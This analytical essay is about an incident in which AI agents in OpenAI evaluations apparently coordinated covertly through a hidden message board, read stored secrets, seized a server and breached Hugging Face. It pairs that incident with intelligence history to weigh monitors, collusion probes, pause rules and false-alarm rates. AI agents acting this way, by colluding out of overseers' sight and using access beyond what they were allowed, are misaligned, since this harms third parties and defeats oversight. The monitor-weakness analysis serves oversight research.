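The clearest failure to notice came over the following eleven days. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on much of its other work, but not on these evaluations. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

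The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for OpenAI's security tools, and took control of a server. The next day OpenAI sent Hugging Face some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The two companies realised only then that they might be investigating the same incident.

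### Whether hindsight explains the failure

OpenAI says the missed signals were clear largely in hindsight. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it writes that they "should have". Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, wrote of the July response that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", according to WIRED.

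The failure to act in May is defensible because the warning was clear only in hindsight. A note from one agent asking for a missing file doesn't look like the start of an attack on another company, and anyone running thousands of agents will see plenty of odd behaviour. That defence is much weaker for 27 June, when responders had already linked the message board to movement through the network.

Jake Williams, a security researcher, asked WIRED why OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests closely once it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, stating that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the internet. That is too simple if only one team knew, but OpenAI was also responsible for getting the information from that team to the people in charge.

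The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the incident. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If this is accurate, employees noticed the problem, connected the evidence and reported it upward, but the executives didn't act on it. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports security complaints dating back to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. These older complaints don't explain any particular decision in June or July, but they make it less likely that the only problem was a message sent to the wrong person.

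The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* points out that two outside researchers found the case by searching the internet and made it public, although OpenAI already knew about it. Fortune reports a claim that OpenAI executives pressed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't answer the claim about executives. Employees who expect such pressure will be slower to report the next incident.

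Nearly everything public about the warnings of May and June comes from OpenAI itself, because it asked the outside investigators to examine only the week of the attack (Fortune, 2026). The Agranat Commission, by contrast, could question the officers involved. Similar questioning may still happen here, since WIRED reports that 15 state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

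### What OpenAI's new rules would have changed

OpenAI announced its response in August 2026. Some of the changes were already in place, and others were still in development. The table lists the main changes and the failures they address.

| Change | Step | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of all training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Noticing | 8–18 July |
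| Fixed triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents | Connecting and reporting upward | 26 May and 27 June |
| A list of the teams that must join each response, including security and safety | Connecting | 5 July |
| A pause if responders can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes | Acting | 27 June and 19 July |
| Clear authority to stop a run or approve its restart | Acting | 27 June and 7 July |
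| Tools that stop every test of one kind at once | Acting | 19 July |

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face in July. This may be somewhat of an overestimate, because OpenAI improved the monitors used in its investigation after learning what the agents had done. Better monitoring would have helped less in May and June, when employees had already seen the message board without it.

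The escalation triggers address those earlier failures more directly. An employee who sees agents exchanging unauthorised messages would no longer have to work out what they mean or persuade a manager that they matter. But the triggers cover only behaviours that somebody thought to list, so an unfamiliar sign would still depend on somebody's judgement, as Siman-Tov's warning did.

On 27 June the agents kept running because nobody had decided to stop them. Under the new 30-minute rule, responders are expected to stop the agents unless they can show conclusively that the alert is false. The rule also protects against deception meant to confuse them. If responders had applied it to the alert of 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and that alert came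 from a different security tool.

A pause makes sense whenever

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *L* is the loss from ignoring a real one, and *C* is the cost of pausing. If a missed breach costs 50 times as much as a pause, responders should pause whenever *p* is above 2%. "Low probability", the Israeli verdict of 5 October, is therefore not a sufficient reason to carry on, since 1% and 15% are both low but call for opposite decisions.

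The rule will produce false alarms. If one severe alert in 50 is real and responders can clear half of the false ones within 30 minutes, they will make about 25 unnecessary pauses for every necessary one. Under the assumptions above, the pauses are still worth making, but they won't feel worthwhile to a team with a release date. After enough unnecessary pauses, responders may start to clear alerts too easily, much as the false alarm of May 1973 made the next alarm harder to believe.

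None of these changes would clearly have helped the two employees who emailed the executives. They were warning about how OpenAI ran its tests in general, and an alert system handles only particular events. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have had a channel for both kinds of warning. They can report mistakes and hazards confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and they usually avoid penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. An AI company could have employees send their warnings to somebody who isn't responsible for the release date.

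### The units that America built and lost twice

After a surprise, governments often create a group whose job is to doubt what everyone else believes. Israel followed the Agranat Commission's advice and strengthened intelligence analysis outside the military, so that one service's assumption would no longer decide everything. Military intelligence also set up a small review unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023, so having one was not enough to prevent surprise. It may still have been useful, because surprises it helped to prevent would leave little trace.

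The United States had trouble keeping such groups. Bruce, who worked in several of them, says they rose and declined twice. In 1982, under its director William Casey, the CIA created its first unit to analyse foreign deception, with fewer than ten analysts. A committee covering all the intelligence agencies followed in 1984, and a CIA course on deception in 1985. Casey left in 1987, and the agency soon broke up the unit, reassigning its analysts and giving their posts to other subjects. It later dropped the course, citing a lack of interest.

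James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, asked about training in deception and learned there was none. He compared this to a navy that doesn't teach its sailors to swim. The agencies rebuilt their capability over the next decade and in 1998 completed a study of deception by ten foreign states. Bruce says this second effort was declining soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and was close to collapse a year or two after the 2002 intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. A graduate programme on deception lasted until 2015 and trained more than 750 people.

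Bruce gives three reasons for the second decline. Detecting deception didn't belong neatly to collection, analysis or counterintelligence, so no department wanted it. Managers also decided that every analyst should look for deception, which gave them a reason to stop employing specialists. And since analysts rarely uncovered a major deception, funding went to work on more immediate threats.

Detecting a deception also caused trouble, because it usually meant showing that colleagues had been fooled. When an analyst worked out that Libya had staged the fire at Rabta, the CIA had to correct reports it had already published, and publishing the discovery was controversial. Bruce concludes that detecting deception wins analysts few allies.

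His case for rebuilding the units is harder to assess. He studied eight major intelligence failures, including the Yom Kippur War, and found that deception contributed to six. But he looked only at failures, and a specialist unit might not have prevented them. Rabta and the underground command centres near Moscow are still the best evidence that specialists can find what others miss.

Bruce's explanation of why the units disappeared is more convincing, and the same pressures exist in an AI company. A team that looks for coordinated deception by agents will find nothing most of the time. When it does find something, the finding may invalidate test results that colleagues have already reported and delay a release. The team therefore needs a budget and a manager independent of the people whose results it checks. It also needs a way to show its value in years when it finds no real deception,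 for example by detecting deceptions that another team has staged.

Bruce considers three arrangements: a separate unit, small groups of specialists who each support several teams, and individual specialists within ordinary teams. He thinks placing individual specialists in teams may be the weakest arrangement without strong support from management. Small groups that support several teams seem the most promising arrangement for overseers of AI agents. On 27 June, the people who knew about the message board were handling a security alert, and a specialist in agents' behaviour working beside them might have seen why the board mattered.

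Some CIA officers had a better reason than embarrassment for resisting the first unit. They remembered when James Angleton, the agency's head of counterintelligence, saw Soviet deception nearly everywhere, and they thought his suspicions had damaged their work.

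## The damage done by suspecting deception everywhere

James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, came to believe that the KGB had a spy high up in the CIA and was protecting that spy with a series of false defectors. Nobody ever found a spy of that rank. In searching for one, the CIA ruined careers, lost genuine sources and confined an innocent man for more than three years.

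### Nosenko and the master plot

The suspicion had good grounds at first. Kim Philby, who had once run British counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, fled to Moscow in January 1963 after three decades as a KGB spy. Heinz Felfe, who did the same job in West Germany, had also worked for the KGB. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, reported that there was also a spy inside American intelligence, and predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him.

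In June 1962 another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, offered the CIA information in Geneva, some of it about operations that Golitsyn had already described. Nosenko also said that the KGB had caught Pyotr Popov, a CIA spy in Soviet military intelligence, by watching the post, so a traitor in the CIA wasn't needed to explain his capture. When Nosenko defected in early 1964, he said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and that the KGB had played no part in the killing. CIA officers who already believed in the hidden spy thought these were exactly the claims a false defector would make.

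The CIA confined Nosenko in April 1964 and tried to make him confess to working for the KGB, which he never did. The "thousand-page" case that Heuer at first found persuasive actually ran to 835 pages and described hundreds of gaps and contradictions. In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), originally a secret study, Heuer shows that many of them fitted an honest defector equally well. Nosenko's accusers could count almost anything against him:

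- If he reported an operation that the CIA knew about, the KGB had lost nothing by revealing it. If he reported a new one, nobody could confirm it.
- When he admitted to lies about his career, his interrogators thought he was covering up the holes they had found.
- When he corrected a translator's mistake, they criticised him for changing his story.
- He suggested two Soviet diplomats whom the CIA might recruit. The CIA had independent evidence that both might be willing, and took it as a sign that the KGB was offering them.

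Nosenko had lied, but mostly to hide embarrassments such as a failed exam and a career that depended on his parents' influence.

About a dozen other sources came under suspicion, some because they supported Nosenko. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer trained to live abroad under a false identity, had volunteered to help the CIA in 1961. His information proved accurate, but it supported Nosenko's account. The CIA arranged for South Africa to arrest him, and he stuck to his story through months of solitary confinement and interrogation. In July 1969 he was traded in a prisoner exchange that the CIA had encouraged despite his pleas. He resisted for four hours before guards handed him to the KGB, which may have executed him.

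John Hart, whom the CIA recalled from retirement to review the case, thought the theory had destroyed the agency's basic method of checking information. In the CIA's *The Monster Plot* (1976), he explains that analysts normally test one source against others. Once every source might belong to the same plot, there were "by definition no longer any valid independent sources". An overseer who takes the warnings about common control too far will likewise have no independent sources for checking what AI agents report.

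Hart concluded that Nosenko had been genuine from the beginning. The best evidence is the information Nosenko provided. He told the Americans where to look for microphones in their Moscow embassy, and they found 52. When a CIA security officer questioned him again in a friendly way in 1967 and 1968, his answers led to at least nine new counterintelligence cases. Later defectors also knew of no plot. But Nosenko's account of how the KGB treated Oswald still puzzled Heuer, and Tennent Bagley, who wrote the 835 pages, never accepted that Nosenko was genuine.

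It's harder to say how much intelligence the CIA lost. Hart had no time to examine most of the affected operations, and he said "nobody knows" how many more Soviet sources the CIA might have gained.

The CIA then became too reluctant to suspect deception. Bruce describes senior operations officers after Angleton as "fiercely unsympathetic" to claims of strategic deception. The editor who introduced Heuer's study writes that clearing Nosenko contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. That is one editor's judgement, but it suggests that false accusations can make people slower to recognise a real traitor.

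### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no significant stocks of either and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme since 1991.

The analysts had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from them before the Gulf War of 1991. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the official inquiry into the failure, this suspicion became a presumption that Iraq had the weapons, and analysts began to require proof that it did not. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements.

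Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes, which it said were for rockets. They were the same size and material as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most agencies still concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, and called Iraq's explanation a "cover story". Satellite images from 2001 contradicted a source codenamed Curveball, who supplied nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons plants. Analysts again blamed Iraqi deception, but Curveball had made up his story.

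The Senate Intelligence Committee reached similar conclusions in July 2004. Its investigators searched some 45,000 pages without finding any "unambiguous" intelligence that Iraq was still producing banned weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. Analysts had attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things. They had also assumed that anyone who denied the weapons existed was lying or didn't know.

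In 2002, analysts noticed more activity at Iraqi ammunition depots and took it as a sign of chemical weapons. They didn't realise how much more often satellites were now photographing the depots. Overseers of AI agents could easily make the same mistake. An overseer who reads twice as many transcripts after a scare will find about twice as many strange ones, even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed, so it is better to track the share of transcripts that look strange than the number.

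The other mistake, which the commission calls "layering", is to build one judgement on another and forget how uncertain the first one was. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a programme, until Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds. The CIA made the same mistake with Loginov. Suppose an officer was 70% sure that Nosenko was false, and thought there was a 70% chance that Loginov was false if Nosenko was. The chance that both were false would then be only 49%.

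Iraq did mislead the inspectors. Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons stocks but kept obstructing inspections, and post-war investigators thought he wanted to look strong. Like Nosenko, he was hiding something other than what his accusers suspected. An AI agent that deletes a log may likewise be hiding a mistake, so the deletion is a reason to find out what the log contained but doesn't prove a plot.

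### Why an empty search can't prove concealment

An empty search can't make it more likely that Iraq had weapons, because a search would certainly find nothing if there were none and only probably find nothing if there were some. If concealment were perfect, an empty search would leave the odds unchanged. If Iraq could hide a weapons programme from nine searches in ten, each empty search would multiply the odds of a programme by 0.9, and ten independent ones would multiply them by about 0.35.

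An overseer who finds no secret messages shouldn't conclude that the agents hide them well, since honest agents don't leave any either. A missing test log, however, can count against the agents, because running the test should have produced one.

There is a general rule behind this. Let *D* be the hypothesis of deception and *E* a possible test result. Then

P(*D*) = P(*E*) × P(*D* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*D* given not *E*).

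Today's probability is the average of the probabilities that could follow the test, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance of a plot and an 80% chance that the logs will be intact. If intact logs would lower the chance of a plot to 5%, damaged logs must raise it to 30%. If both results would raise it, the overseer has made a mistake. Nosenko's accusers made this mistake when they became more suspicious whether or not other sources confirmed what he said.

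### How many alarms are real

Even an overseer who reasons correctly about each case will make many false accusations if deception is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agent runs belong to a coordinated deception. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs raises 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. If one run in ten were deceptive, 83% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

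One remedy is to act only when two monitors agree. If they are independent, both will flag about 8 of the deceptive runs (0.9² × 10) and only 4 of the honest ones (0.02² × 9,990). But monitors built on similar models, or reading the same text, may make the same mistakes. The table shows the effect of increasing overlap in their false alarms, assuming they still catch real cases independently.

| Chance that the second monitor repeats a false alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
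|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 10% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 50% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 100% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

The errors of the AI judges described earlier coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. If the false alarms of two monitors did the same, there would be about 31 joint false alarms, and only 21% of all joint alarms would be real. A monitor that reads messages and a check on billing records are more likely to be independent than two models reading the same transcript.

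Few studies of collusion monitors measure false alarms well. The next table takes the rates that Mohsin and Rahman measured and applies them to 10,000 groups of agents, 10 of which are colluding. The last row assumes that the probe still catches 86% of colluding groups on an unfamiliar task.

| Monitor | Share of collusion caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
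|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of agents' public positions | 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Probe for the decision to collude | 45% | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Probe that mostly detects the instruction | 86% | 1% | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
| The instruction probe on an unfamiliar task | 86% | 2.5–4% | 8.6 | 250–400 | 2–3% |

These figures may be too pessimistic, because Mohsin and Rahman deliberately included honest groups that looked suspicious. But they also found that rewording the agents' prompts alone broke the guarantee that false alarms would stay below a chosen rate.

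Finding one participant in a coordinated deception can lead the overseer to the rest. Suppose that ten of about 10,000 runs belong to one scheme, and that a stricter threshold reduces false alarms to 0.1% but catches only 30% of deceptive runs. The monitor would then raise about 10 false alarms and 3 true ones, and the chance of missing all ten participants would be only about 3% (0.7¹⁰). This assumes that the monitor misses each one independently, but copies of one model may all evade it in the same way.

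### What false suspicion costs

At an hour per alarm, checking all 209 alarms from the first monitor would take one person more than five weeks. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 96% of the time, but would miss all nine deceptive runs. Analysing Nosenko's information also took a lot of time. Angleton said that officials had spent "several thousand man-hours" on it, according to The Washington Times (2023).

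An overseer who can't distinguish collusion from teamwork may forbid agents to communicate at all. Honest agents would then repeat each other's work and be unable to correct each other's mistakes. Dishonest ones might communicate anyway, as the July agents did. An approved channel that records every message seems better. Honest agents would have less reason to communicate outside it, so messages sent elsewhere would be stronger evidence of collusion.

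Punishing agents on weak evidence can also teach them that refusing to collude gains them little. Suppose a developer used the detector described earlier, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, and deducted 20 points from every flagged agent during training. Refusing would save an agent only 0.6 points on average (0.03 × 20). Successful collusion could easily earn more than that, so training would favour it.

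Agents that report misconduct are especially at risk of being wrongly suspected, because they have to know something about it to report it. If a developer treats that knowledge as a sign of guilt, as the CIA did with Loginov, training may teach agents to keep quiet.

Hostile questioning can also spoil the evidence. Nosenko's interrogators used the polygraph to pressure him, which made it useless for testing whether he was telling the truth. An AI agent may be even easier to push into a false confession, since models often go along with what a user insists on. An overseer can first ask saved copies of the agent neutral questions, and check any confession against the logs.

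### Keeping the hypothesis testable

Heuer advises against dropping a deception hypothesis just because there is no evidence for it yet, and he repeats this advice in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*. The advice is sensible at the start of an inquiry, but analysts then need a way to reject the hypothesis if it is wrong.

Heuer's study of Nosenko suggests checking a suspicion of deception with what he calls the predictive test. The analyst assumes that the deception is real, writes down what should happen next, and waits to see whether it does. The master plot theory implied that Nosenko would probably break under interrogation, that investigators would find the spy in the CIA, and that Nosenko's leads would expose only people the KGB could afford to lose. Nosenko didn't break, nobody found the spy, and a significant number of the leads exposed valuable KGB spies. But nobody had written these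 predictions down, so believers could explain away each failure, often by making the plot bigger.

An overseer who suspects that the five agents are hiding a flaw could predict that, if they are, there is a 90% chance that isolated copies with nothing to gain from hiding it will report one. If the copies report nothing, the odds that the agents are hiding a flaw should fall to about a tenth of what they were. The prediction should also set a date and concern something that can realistically happen. The Iraq analysts said that specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source would have changed their minds about the nuclear programme, but they were unlikely to get it.

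It also helps to limit the number of anomalies used as evidence of deception. In 1968 the CIA asked three officers with different views to reconsider the evidence against Nosenko. If any of them thought an anomaly was important, the other two had to address it. This reduced the hundreds of anomalies to 14. The officers voted two to one that Nosenko was genuine, and even the dissenter, who had been one of the theory's main advocates, became much less sure of it. An overseer could use the same procedure before accusing a group of agents, with at least one reviewer who thinks the agents are honest.

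Investigators can also ask what the deceiver would have to give up for the supposed deception to work. The KGB would have had to sacrifice many secrets to carry out the master plot, and Heuer thinks a complete list of them would have been one of the best arguments against the plot's existence. This test is weaker for AI agents, because a deceptive agent gives up little by doing minor tasks honestly. It is more useful when an agent reveals something that a plotter would need, such as a hidden message board. Even then, a deceiver with enough at stake might make that sacrifice.

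The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. As with the decision to pause, a response is worthwhile when the chance of deception is greater than the loss the response would cause divided by the loss it would prevent. The table is based on the assumptions that an undetected deception would cause a loss of 500 units and that each response would prevent all of that loss.

| Response | Cost if the agents are honest | Worthwhile if the chance of deception is above |
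|---|---|---|
| Run another check on different evidence | 1 | 0.2% |
| Pause the run and preserve its records | 10 | 2% |
| Discard the reports and repeat the work | 100 | 20% |
| Retrain or withdraw the model | 400 | 80% |

On these figures, an alarm that is real 4% of the time justifies another check and a pause. When two independent monitors agree, the alarm is real 67% of the time, which justifies repeating the work but not retraining the model. Once a pause has removed most of the danger, the more disruptive responses need even stronger evidence.

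The CIA considered a middle course at least once. In November 1964, Bagley and a colleague discussed one of the diplomats Nosenko had suggested with Richard Helms, then the CIA's head of operations. Bagley and his colleague believed the KGB was offering the man, but thought the agency could use his information and "sort the good from the bad". Helms doubted it was worth trying, because the same work had already taken months with Nosenko. Sorting good reports from bad should be quicker with AI agents, since an overseer can often repeat the work behind a doubtful report.
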